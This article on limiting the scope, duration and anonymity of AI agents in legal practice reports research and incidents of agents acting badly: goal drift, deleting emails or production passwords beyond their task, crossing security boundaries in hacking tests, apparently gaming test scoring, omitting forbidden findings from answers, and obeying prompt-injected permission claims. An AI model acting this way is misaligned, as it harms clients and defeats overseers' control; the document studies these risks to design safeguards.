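# Limiting the scope, duration and anonymity of AI agents in law and other professional services

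## AI agents, client engagements and delegated authority

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through tools such as file stores, email or court filing portals. Law firms and other professional practices now give these agents work that used to go to junior staff. A professional who delegates work to another person normally settles what that person may do, when the job ends, and who answers to the client if it goes wrong. Limits on scope, duration and anonymity cover the same points for AI agents. The agent works only on one client's business, its authority expires, and a named professional answers for what it does.

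### A due diligence review, step by step

Due diligence is the investigation a buyer makes before committing to a purchase. When one company buys another, the seller puts the target's contracts, leases and tax filings in an online repository called a data room, and the buyer's lawyers check them for problems. A common concern is the change-of-control clause, which lets a customer or supplier end a contract if the company changes hands. Mondaq's *AI Is Rewiring M&A Practice* gives an example of an instruction a junior associate might type: find every contract that needs a third party's consent or that the other side can end if control changes, and list for each one the other party, the wording that triggers the clause and the time left on the contract.

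When an associate uploads contracts to a chatbot and gets back a table with errors, nothing outside the conversation has changed yet. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) use this to distinguish text generators from agents. They argue that a text generator can do less harm because it is passive, and a human user still has to interpret its output and act on it.

With an agent, the associate states the goal and the system fetches the documents itself. A language model on its own produces only text, so other software has to carry out the actions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) explains that developers list the available tools, and the format each one requires, in hidden instructions that accompany the user's request. When the task calls for a document, the model generates structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. Ordinary software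 intercepts that text, runs the tool and returns the result. The software calls the tool through an API (application programming interface), a specification of what one program must send another to get a given response. The agent repeats this cycle until it finishes the task or something stops it.

The diligence review starts with retrieval. The software sends the data room a search request and a credential (digital proof, such as a key or token, that lets an agent use a system). The data room checks the credential and returns the contracts. Nothing in the data room has changed, but the seller's confidential text is now in the model's working material, and possibly on another company's servers.

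The model then puts the clauses into a table and drafts a memo from it. Another tool call saves the memo in the firm's document system, possibly overwriting an earlier version. Computer scientists call saving the memo a side effect because it changes the state of something outside the program.

An agent can send the memo to the client with one more call, this time to the email tool. In *Governing agentic AI in legal practice*, Walker compares a model's drafting error with an agent's. If a model drafts a clause wrongly, the error is an inconvenience, since a lawyer reviews the draft before the client sees it. If an agent drafts the wrong clause, updates the contract and emails it out, no lawyer reviews it first.

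Few systems have to run from start to finish without a pause. Martin (2025), in *The AI Law Professor*, distinguished agentic workflows, in which a human approves each step, from true agents, which plan and act without constant intervention. In August 2025 he thought that true agents did not yet exist and that giving serious work to the nearest candidates would be reckless. His distinction has held up better than that assessment. The same product can fall into either category, depending on whether the firm lets it send email without approval.

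### What firms use agents for in late 2026

Adoption figures for law firms mostly cover generative AI in general, so they set an upper limit on the use of agents. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports a survey released on 5 November by Best Lawyers, a company that ranks firms. Among US firms with 20 or more lawyers, 28% said they had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the figure was 56%, up from 23%. Of those larger firms, 95% had clear policies on using AI in client matters, compared with 26% of solo practitioners.

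Evidence about agents comes largely from the companies that sell them. Observer's *How Harvey's 31-Year-Old CEO Winston Weinberg Is Reshaping Big Law with A.I.* (2026) found that more than half of the hundred largest US law firms use Harvey, a legal AI company. Harvey announced in May 2026 that over 500 ready-made agents were live on its platform, and its *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You* (2026) adds that legal teams had built more than 25,000 of their own. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that by September Harvey's co-founder claimed more than 3,000 customers. The number of agents built is little evidence of how many work on live matters or what they have permission to do. Harvey describes the custom agents as text-based, which suggests that many analyse and draft but do little else.

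The named projects mostly involve document-heavy work. Thomson Reuters made a "fully agentic" version of its CoCounsel Legal product generally available on 20 August. According to the company's own release (Thomson Reuters, 2026), the product plans and carries out multi-step research and drafting, while lawyers remain responsible for strategy and final decisions. Ropes & Gray is building a diligence tool with OpenAI that follows the steps its lawyers take in a data room and aims to produce issue-level reports in hours, compared with several days for manual review. Sugue (2026) notes in *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* that lawyers will oversee the output and that the firm gave no deployment timetable. Lewallen (2026) reported in *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* that Latham & Watkins is developing such tools with Harvey, months after its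 rival Kirkland & Ellis partnered with the software company Palantir on an investment funds project. These descriptions suggest that retrieval and drafting tools are well advanced, but that firms still send out the work themselves.

Several vendors are selling AI tools with broad access to a firm's data, which conflicts with confining an agent to one client's work. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey and PacerPro Announce Partnership To Connect Docket Data*, describes an integration that gives teams working in Harvey access to a firm's complete litigation record, including past matters. The conflict is mild in that case because court filings are mostly public. The legal software company Litera goes further, advertising "one agent, one dataset" for every partner, associate and business development lead in a firm. By contrast, parties to deals now sometimes sign confidentiality agreements that restrict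 putting diligence material through AI tools at all, according to Legal 500's *How AI Is Democratizing M&A For Buyers And Investors* (2026).

### The engagement and the duties that come with it

An engagement, which lawyers call a matter, is one defined piece of work for one client. Handling a client's purchase of a company is one engagement, and defending the same client against an employment claim is another. The firm usually records the terms in an engagement letter, which identifies the client, describes the work and what falls outside it, names the people responsible, sets the fees and often states when the job ends. This letter is the closest thing most firms have to a written specification for an agent, but an instruction such as "Advise on the acquisition" does not list folders or email addresses, so someone has to translate it into permissions.

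Lawyers' professional duties apply whether or not the engagement letter mentions them. Confidentiality requires lawyers to keep what they learn about a client's affairs private unless the client consents or the law allows disclosure, and this duty continues after the engagement ends. Competence requires the knowledge, skill and care that the work demands, which for an AI tool includes knowing how it fails. Supervision requires lawyers who direct others to take reasonable steps to ensure that those people's conduct meets the lawyer's own obligations. In the diligence review, an associate who lets the agent search the wrong client's folder already has a confidentiality problem. An associate who forwards the table without opening the contracts has a competence problem, and a partner who never asked whether the associate had checked them may have a supervision problem.

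In *Exposing the Risk Surface of Agentic AI in the Practice of Law*, Murray (2026) argues that agents create risks in legal practice well beyond leaked confidences and invented citations. These include unauthorised acts, misuse of tools, leaks through an agent's memory, and failures that cascade from one agent to another. He connects these risks to duties across the American Bar Association's model conduct rules and concludes that the human lawyer remains ultimately responsible.

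The three limits address different parts of that exposure. Confining an agent to one engagement is meant to prevent drift, the movement of its goals, information, permissions or duties beyond its assignment. Law firms already confine people in a similar way with ethical walls, which keep one client's confidences from colleagues on a conflicting matter. Making the agent's authority expire addresses the risk that a credential still works after the deal has closed, when nobody is watching it and a thief or a confused agent could use it. Naming a professional who answers for the agent is a remedy for anonymous action, which nobody can trace to a particular agent and the person it acted for. A firm can write all three limits into an authority budget, which sets the most an agent may do on an engagement before a human must approve.

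### The law of agency

The limits on AI agents draw heavily on agency law, the old body of rules for people who act on behalf of others. The person who delegates is the principal, the person who acts is the agent, and anyone who deals with the agent is a third party. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential but non-binding summary of American common law, an agency relationship arises when the principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent then owes the principal fiduciary duties, above all loyalty, the duty to put the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own.

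Actual authority, which sets the scope of what an agent may do, comes from the principal's words and conduct. It includes implied authority, which covers what the agent reasonably understands the task to need, since no principal can spell out everything. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who tells an assistant to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. and to spend no more than $100. If the assistant picks a $95 service over a $75 one because it seems more dependable, that is probably within authority. If the assistant spends $150, the act exceeds that authority and the assistant may have to pay the extra $50. In Desai and Riedl's version, the principal says only that the delivery is urgent, and an assistant who chooses a $150 service over a $100 one is probably authorised. The assistant spends $150 in both cases, so the difference in liability comes from the principal's instruction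 about price.

An agent that acts outside the scope of its authority can become personally liable, lose pay and owe damages. When the agent stays within that scope, the principal must reimburse its costs and honor the contracts it makes. Third parties also have some protection, because apparent authority can bind the principal even without actual authority if the principal's own conduct gave them reason to believe the agent was authorized.

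The principal can end the agency by revoking the agent's authority, but third parties may continue to rely on the agent's apparent authority until they have reason to know of the revocation. An agent who makes a contract without revealing the principal's existence or identity becomes a party to the contract, because the third party could assess only the agent.

The limits on scope, duration and anonymity have precedents in the rules for human agents on scope of authority, termination and disclosure of the principal. A law firm is itself its client's agent. When the firm assigns work on the client's matter to an AI agent, it delegates authority that it holds only on the client's behalf, and it cannot delegate more than it has.

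### How far the analogy carries

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents at common law, though some scholars dissent. He uses agency law only as a framework for analysis. Desai and Riedl also reject the view that AI systems are legally agents. They use agency law to identify harms, then look for engineering that prevents them. They think this engineering already exists, and that software architecture restrains AI agents in ways "arguably stronger" than the law restrains people.

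Their main example is a historian who asks a shopping agent to buy any reference on an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent orders a rare book that two sellers' pricing algorithms have bid up to $24 million. The card company's system declines the charge because it exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports that it could not buy the book. A human agent who overspends faces a claim afterwards, whereas here the system prevented the purchase. The same argument applies to information. A principal can require a human agent to report back, but the human has plenty of room to disobey, while software has little. A system on the other side of a transaction can also demand proof of who the principal is, whereas people have often had to take an agent's word for it.

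This argument is persuasive for acts that a machine can check against a number or a list. A data room that accepts only the credential issued for this deal will refuse any other, however plausible the request. But the example depends on the card company, an outsider with its own money at stake. Mail servers do not check whether a well-formed message from a valid account is going to the wrong client. The firm would have to build that check itself, because no one else has much reason to.

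A second weakness is that an agent can make mistakes without exceeding its limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent authorised to handle grievances and refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. If it grants a refund within the ceiling on a false premise, it has still acted within actual authority, and the department is bound. Similarly, a due diligence agent acts within its authority even if it misreads a clause, provided it is working on the right contract and matter and its credential hasn't expired. Desai and Riedl also acknowledge that some agents get around barriers that depend on the agent not knowing which APIs exist, because they operate a computer's mouse and keyboard or its command line. They correctly answer that these agents must normally still get past authentication, but they don't have to if a lawyer is already logged in.

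*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and colleagues submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, is more sceptical of the analogy between AI agents and legal agents. It first questions who the principal is, since a company trains the model, another may host it, a developer writes its instructions, and a user types the request. The answer also depends on the arrangement. Someone who books a flight through an airline's own AI agent, for example, is at best a third party, however helpful the agent is. Loyalty raises the same difficulty, because developers' instructions override users' instructions for safety, and removing the developers' instructions would leave a system that also carries out illegal orders.

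They then consider whether the AI could be a subagent, an agent's agent. A subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it. Software meets neither condition. They conclude by elimination that the party that deploys the system is the legal agent and is fully responsible for what the system does. This result is useful for law firms because it makes the firm responsible for the AI's work, as a client would expect.

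The analogy does not settle how to treat an act outside the configured scope. Employers answer for employees' wrongs only within the scope of employment, and courts consider, among other things, whether the employee was pursuing personal ends. Cheong and colleagues reason that software almost never has personal ends, so the deployer should answer for every deviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a different test, based on an Indian case about an employee's fraud: whether the act fell within the configured scope. Under that test, a firm could use its own permission settings as a defence. The first approach seems better for clients, who did not choose the settings and usually cannot see them.

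### Why the sanctions fall on people

Nobody can sue an AI agent, discipline it or strike it off the roll of practitioners. It has no assets from which to pay damages and no licence to lose. Legal sanctions also deter people from misconduct before it happens. In an example from Cheong and colleagues, a seller tells an estate agent to describe a cracked house as well maintained. A human agent refuses, thinking of the licensing board, a lawsuit from the buyers and an insurance policy that may not cover fraud. A model without safety training drafts the false disclosure, and one with safety training refuses because its developer trained it to, rather than to avoid sanctions. Desai and Riedl warn against treating the numerical penalties used in training as a substitute for punishment. A firm can and should revoke an agent's credential, but the same model can be back at work under a new one that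 afternoon, whereas a lawyer who has been struck off cannot resume practice by getting a new credential.

A company is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that its AI agent is a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada suggested this to a tribunal in British Columbia after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

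That leaves the vendor, the firm and the individual lawyer. Vendors can limit their exposure through contractual liability caps, arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, and Cheong and colleagues point out that most fields in which AI agents operate have no statutory duties that would prevent this. Lawyers are an exception because they are licensed, and some of their obligations apply regardless of what a contract says. A firm may recover some money from its vendor but cannot transfer a disciplinary finding to it.

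The same paper warns that approvals can shift blame unfairly, since a provider can ask users to confirm actions after the fact and then treat any harm as the result of the users' own decision. This could also happen inside a firm if a partner had an associate click through an agent's work. Discipline deters only if it reaches someone who could have prevented the act, which requires a record of who started the agent and on what terms. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that no technical legal infrastructure yet attributes liability between agents and their principals in real time, within or across organisations.

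## Drift: how an agent's work moves beyond its assignment

The usual argument for limiting AI agents is that they drift. People use "drift" for at least five different problems, and a limit that prevents one may do nothing about another.

### Five problems with one name

An agent's goal can change during a long run. Suppose a buyer's lawyers ask an agent to find every clause in the target company's contracts that could hurt their client. Over several days the agent also reads emails in which the deal team complains that the review is delaying the closing, and it starts to grade doubtful clauses as low risk. Nobody has changed its instructions, but it is now trying to help the deal close on time rather than to find every harmful clause.

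Information can carry over from an earlier task. An agent that helped one client prepare a bid may still have that client's top price in its memory when a lawyer asks it to advise a rival bidder. The figure can then shape the advice without appearing in it.

Permissions can accumulate. For example, an agent starts with read access to one data room. An associate adds write access to the document system so it can save memos, and somebody else connects an email account on the night of a filing. Each permission is added for a good reason, but nobody removes any of them.

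The firm can also give the agent increasingly consequential work. The agent might start by summarising leases, then draft advice about them, and a year later send routine advice to clients after a partner has only glanced at it. The agent may have done nothing wrong throughout, because the firm changed the assignment.

Lastly, text that the agent reads can redirect it. A contract, web page or email from the other side may contain words that the agent treats as an instruction or permission. Security researchers call this prompt injection when someone plants the text deliberately.

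Researchers have run many experiments on changing goals, forgotten rules and redirection. A firm's growing reliance on an agent is much harder to test in a laboratory because it depends on the people who review the work.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment firm

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. Each model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation, set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every stock served one goal at the expense of the other. In each simulated quarter, the model saw new prices and bought or sold stocks. News articles and emails from stakeholders argued for the opposite goal but never ordered the model to adopt it.

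The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one without this pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into stocks that fitted its goal without the pressure, and 60% with it, had a drift score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each set-up. The longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

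When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which told the model to ignore the competing goal completely, removed nearly all the drift.

It was less effective in a harder version, in which the model had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Most models drifted further the longer the profit phase lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases across 240 of these runs, but in the hardest conditions it failed to sell some of the polluting stocks it already held. Failure to undo earlier choices was the more common form of drift in every model. If a lawyer told a contract-drafting agent to soften an aggressive first draft, the agent could fail in the same way by writing conciliatory new clauses but leaving the old ones unchanged.

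Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit phase with filler text of the same length produced much less drift. Replacing the model's own earlier replies with random strings produced more drift, and the effect grew as the number of strings increased. They infer that models copy the pattern of behaviour already in the conversation, though they call this evidence only suggestive. If they are right, what an agent did during a session matters more to a firm than how long the session has lasted.

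The test has limits. Few real assignments give an agent two directly opposed goals or subject it to such persistent pressure by email. The researchers also advised against using the test to compare later models, because the best model had already performed almost perfectly on it.

### Whether newer models drift less

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original trading simulation with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 steps under pressure, these models all showed zero or near-zero drift. Only GPT-4o mini, the older model kept for comparison, drifted.

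The improvement was fragile when the newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Versions that reason at length before answering resisted better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal and still failed to bring the portfolio back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the trading experiments. A firm could have the same problem if it uses a cheap model to start a review and a stronger one to finish it.

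Another of their experiments more closely resembles reusing an agent on a second matter. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to call for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, apparently giving the old conversation more weight than the new instructions.

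Results also vary with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, models were assigned to see insured patients first but faced pressure to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models returned fully to the assigned goal after taking over from one that had drifted, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, used a more realistic workload. They gave coding agents 12 tasks in succession, with a rule in the system prompt and arguments against it in the code comments. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 in ten runs per condition. In one condition, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier security check, and the comments contained arguments for a fresh check each time. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task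 it was breaking it in every run. The other two models seldom broke it. GPT-5 mini had been among the steadiest models under pressure in the trading simulation, so a good score on one drift test is weak evidence about performance on another.

GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 moved towards privacy and security much more readily than away from them. Even a move towards privacy can breach an assignment. If a court orders a client to produce unredacted documents, an agent that starts blacking out names disobeys both the lawyer and the court.

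### Forgotten rules and overeager work

An agent can keep its goal but lose track of a condition attached to it. For example, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long, unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume tidying without repeating the condition, and the agent starts deleting emails without asking. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 103 such scenarios, with no attacker and no pressure to break the rule.

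In cases with a long history, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the earlier rule 12.4% of the time. The rate was 11.5% when counting only cases in which the model obeyed the rule if it appeared in the current request. Four other large models had rates between 6.8% and 9.1%. Repeating the rule in the current request cut GPT-5.5's breaches to 1%, even with a long history. A partner who tells an agent on Monday not to contact the target's employees should therefore repeat the instruction in Thursday's request.

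Over a long conversation, agents may stop obeying prohibitions sooner than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models investigate a software fault under eight formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this pattern. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed almost all of its rules throughout.

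Confidentiality consists largely of prohibitions, so the finding would matter a great deal to lawyers if it held for confidentiality rules. A partner who saw the right matter number on every page could not tell from that whether the agent was still keeping the client's secrets. But Gamage tested bullet points and headings, and nobody yet knows whether agents stop following a ban on disclosure at a similar rate.

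An agent can overreach without a long history. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as clearing rubbish out of a folder, and recorded whether they also did anything nobody had asked for. In one scenario, several agents deleted the only copy of a set of production passwords. The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and the researchers ran about 7,500 trials across four products and six models.

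How often agents acted outside their scope depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had out-of-scope actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In three products that are more permissive, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. The effect of the software is encouraging for firms whose agents have been accumulating permissions, because changing an agent's settings is much easier than retraining a model.

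### The incidents of 2026 and what cyber tests can show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

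The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published figures for the preceding model in the same month. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase suggests that newer models don't always stay closer to their assignments, though some of it may reflect greater ability, since completing an attack takes skill as well as disregard for a boundary.

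*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured models' hacking ability separately from their restraint. It used 30 security tasks in which a client sets a boundary, each impossible to complete without crossing it. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without the boundary. When it applied, the share of runs that stayed inside it ranged from 34.4% to 86.7% across models. Claude Opus 4.8 was a more capable hacker than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when no boundary applied, but it respected the boundary about twice as often, so a more capable model is not necessarily less restrained.

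The important result for a law firm is that an agent can cross a clear boundary to finish the job, even when no one is attacking it. Caldwell and colleagues wrote each boundary as both a casual message and a formal brief with numbered rules, and neither version consistently worked better overall. Pasting the engagement letter into the prompt is therefore unlikely to be enough to keep an agent within its assignment.

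Inspecting only the finished work also misses many violations. An automatic check of the agents' final answers caught 227 violations, and an AI judge that read the full record of each run found 331 more. The judge tended to flag too many, but in 46 of its cases the record proved that the agent had obtained the forbidden information and left it out of its answer. Likewise, a partner reading a clean memo could not tell that the agent had searched another client's folder while preparing it.

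The percentages do not transfer to legal work. A diligence agent can normally finish its review inside the data room, whereas ScopeBench's tasks had no permitted route to the goal. ScopeBench treats its violation rates as an upper bound for tasks that have a permitted route. A model may recognise a hacking exercise as a game and behave differently with a real client. The UK institute also ran GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.

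Cyber tests can also understate the legal problem because they count breaches that are fairly easy to identify, such as logging in as somebody else. A lawyer's agent can do wrong by using a document that the firm properly holds for a different client, and no cyber benchmark measures how often that happens.

### Redirection by what the agent reads

Defences against prompt injection mostly look for commands hidden in documents. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that this overlooks messages that only claim a permission. Suppose an email from the other side's lawyers states that the client has agreed to share its valuation. Sending the valuation is proper if the statement is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false. They conclude, in what they call an informal argument, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without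 also blocking some legitimate requests.

Their experiments suggest that agents exceed their permissions even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In one set, users gave an email assistant read-only tasks, such as summarising pending legal correspondence. The emails contained ordinary requests for a reply. An assistant based on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, replied about half the time, and a version with extra training against injection did so in 85% of cases. In another set, a single message contained several requests, and agents applied the permission for one request to another in up to 65% of cases. A client who approves sending the signed contract and mentions the board minutes in the same email might find that the agent has sent both.

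The impossibility argument applies to an agent that has to judge a claim only from the text it is given. A firm can usually check the supposed approval against its own records or telephone the client, and hold the email until somebody has done so. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep approvals outside the agent's conversation, somewhere the other side cannot write them.

### From drift to limits

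The argument from drift to limits has four premises:

1. An agent that handles many tasks will sometimes act outside its assignment.
2. Better models and clearer instructions will make this rarer but will not end it.
3. In professional work, a single act of this kind can do harm that nobody can undo.
4. Limits enforced outside the model reduce the number of such acts or the damage that each can do.

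It follows that firms should limit even an agent with a clean record.

The experiments strongly support the claim that agents sometimes overreach, although nobody has measured how often they do so in law firms. The prediction that better models will never end the problem is less certain. Some weaknesses have nearly disappeared from GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B, but new tests keep revealing others, as tests in October 2026 did when GPT-5.5 forgot rules.

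Irreversible harm is easy to show when an agent discloses a client's secret, because the disclosure can't be undone. It is harder to show for drafts that a lawyer reads before they leave the firm, so the case for strict limits is much stronger for sending, filing and sharing than for drafting.

Limits help only when they match the problem. Isolating each matter keeps one client's information out of another's work, but it does not stop an agent from misreading a clause. Expiring credentials remove the permissions an agent has accumulated, but its goal can shift on the first afternoon, before the credentials expire. Neither limit prevents partners from trusting the agent with too much.

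### Small risks over many tasks

The case for limiting an agent that rarely errs is that small risks accumulate over many tasks. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of acting outside its scope on any one task. Over 200 independent tasks, its chance of staying within scope every time is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%, so its chance of acting outside its scope at least once is about 63%.

The 0.5% rate is an illustration, but it falls near the bottom of the range that Qu and colleagues measured. At their lowest rate, 0.2%, the chance of at least one overreach in 200 tasks would still be about 33%. But all their scenarios contained an opportunity to overreach, so the rate on ordinary work may well be lower.

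Real tasks are not independent either. If one bad template causes all the errors, they will come in a batch, and the chance of having at least one will be lower than for independent tasks with the same average error rate. Shen and colleagues prove a version that does not need independence. It assumes only that the chance of a breach on the next task is always at least some fixed amount ε, however well the agent has behaved so far. The chance of completing each further task without a breach is then at most 1 − ε, so the chance of at least one breach in n tasks is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

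That assumption can fail if the risk per task keeps shrinking. If the risk starts at 0.5% and halves after every task, the total never exceeds 1%, however long the agent works. A firm that finds and fixes the cause of each near miss is trying to reduce its risk in a similar way.

Restarting the agent, so that each piece of work begins with an empty conversation and no stored memory, removes the added risk from earlier work but does not lower the error rate within each task. If that rate stays at 0.5%, splitting the 200 tasks into 20 fresh runs of ten leaves the chance of a breach at 63%. If it instead rises to 1% after the first ten tasks of a run, one continuous run of 200 tasks has about an 86% chance of a breach, and restarting after every ten lowers that to 63%.

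A restart also deletes any rule that existed only in the old conversation, so someone has to add it again. To lower the 63% itself, the firm needs a control that acts on individual tasks. A control that blocked nine out of ten out-of-scope acts would cut the figure to about 10%.

### Obedience and enforcement

In November 2026 the philosopher Tom Sorell, with Josh Kelsall and Maria Liakata, asked in Legal Futures whether the year's incidents had lessons for lawyers. In *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking*, they blame the training of general-purpose models, which they think has put too little weight on following rules while carrying out users' tasks. This matters to law firms because some lawyers prefer these models to specialised legal products.

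One example is Zack Shapiro, an American deal lawyer who has built his own playbook for mergers into Anthropic's Claude. By his account, Claude researches the law, tracks successive versions of contracts and drafts replies in his style, which saves him the cost of several associates. The night before one closing, the buyer's lawyers demanded new terms. Within minutes, Claude found that two of them contradicted what the buyer's side had already confirmed.

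Shapiro reviews the drafts, so he has a chance to catch a model that bends the rules. But the playbook draws partly on Claude's analysis of their past conversations across many transactions. Lawyers may carry negotiating technique from one client to the next, though not a client's confidential price. A playbook built this way could contain both, even if the model obeyed every instruction.

If Sorell and his co-authors are right about training, adding rules to a playbook will offer limited protection. Enforced permissions, such as a data room that accepts only one deal's credential, are the best answer because they do not depend on the agent following its instructions. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot arm. The system stores an obstacle's position outside the model's conversation and checks the planned route before the arm moves, because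 a safety rule near the start of a long conversation loses influence even over stronger models.

Shen and colleagues combined a reminder with a check of this kind. Their software stored each safety rule when the user first gave it and restored it when a related task came up. A fixed program then examined every proposed action before it took effect. In their tests, GPT-5.5's breach rate fell from 11.5% to zero. However, the program can enforce a rule only if a language model has first recognised it.

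Enforcement also depends on how well the barrier holds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. Even a barrier that holds does not prevent the mistakes an agent makes within its authority, which a lawyer still has to catch.

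## Confining an agent to one engagement

An agent cannot carry one client's secrets into another client's work if it never had access to both. A law firm's main defence is therefore the permissions it gives the agent.

### Three permission designs

An agent with firm-wide access can search everything the firm holds. An agent with inherited access can open whatever the lawyer using it can open. An agent with matter-level access can open only the files of the matter it is working on, even if the lawyer can open more.

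Firm-wide access gives the agent the most material and takes the least work to set up. But it lets people use the agent to reach documents that the firm's document system would block them from seeing. Epiq, a legal services company, warns in National Law Review's *Protecting Your Law Firm in the Age of AI* that a single prompt may get around an ethical wall unless software checks permissions when the agent retrieves a document.

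Inherited access closes that route, but it fails when one lawyer works for two clients. Suppose a partner acts for two software companies, Alder and Birch, which are buying different businesses. The deals don't conflict, so the firm can properly act on both. The partner asks an agent what cap on the seller's liability Alder should accept. The agent searches every file the partner can open and finds a board paper in which Birch agrees to accept a cap of 10% of the price. It then drafts a memo advising Alder to accept 10%, on the grounds that a comparable buyer is about to do so.

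Every permission check in this example succeeded, because the partner was entitled to read both files. A partner who remembered Birch's figure would know not to pass it to Alder. A firm that lets an agent inherit the partner's access is relying on the agent to show the same restraint.

With matter-level access, the agent's credential opens only Alder's purchase file, so a search for liability caps never reaches Birch's board paper. The partner could still paste Birch's figure into the conversation. Because the limit applies only to the agent, preventing this depends on the partner's own duties.

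### Ethical walls and the rules behind them

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to keep client information confidential. Rule 1.7 restricts representing a client whose interests conflict with another current client's, and prohibits representing both sides of the same lawsuit (Spahn, 2022, *ABA Model Rules Specific Notes*). Rule 1.8 covers particular conflicts and forbids using a client's information to that client's disadvantage without informed consent. Rule 1.9 extends protection to former clients.

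Rule 1.10 applies one lawyer's conflict of interest to the whole firm. The Kansas version, *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, bars lawyers in a firm from knowingly representing a client if any one of them, practising alone, would have to refuse. A firm of 2,000 lawyers could therefore lose a client because of what one new recruit learned in a previous job.

A firm that hires a lawyer with a conflict of interest usually sets up an ethical wall, which the rules call a screen. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* let the firm keep the client if it screens the new lawyer from the matter in time and gives that lawyer no share of the fee. California's definition, quoted in the California Lawyers Association's *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2023), also requires procedures that stop other lawyers and staff from discussing the matter with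 the screened lawyer. To enforce a screen, firms lock folders, restrict email groups and send written notices.

Walls work only in limited circumstances. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* summarises an Illinois opinion under which a firm can screen a lawyer who is joining, but cannot use screens to insulate existing members from each other's conflicts. Software that enforces walls perfectly would not change this rule. A wall would not have helped Birch either, because walls separate people and the same partner was on both deals.

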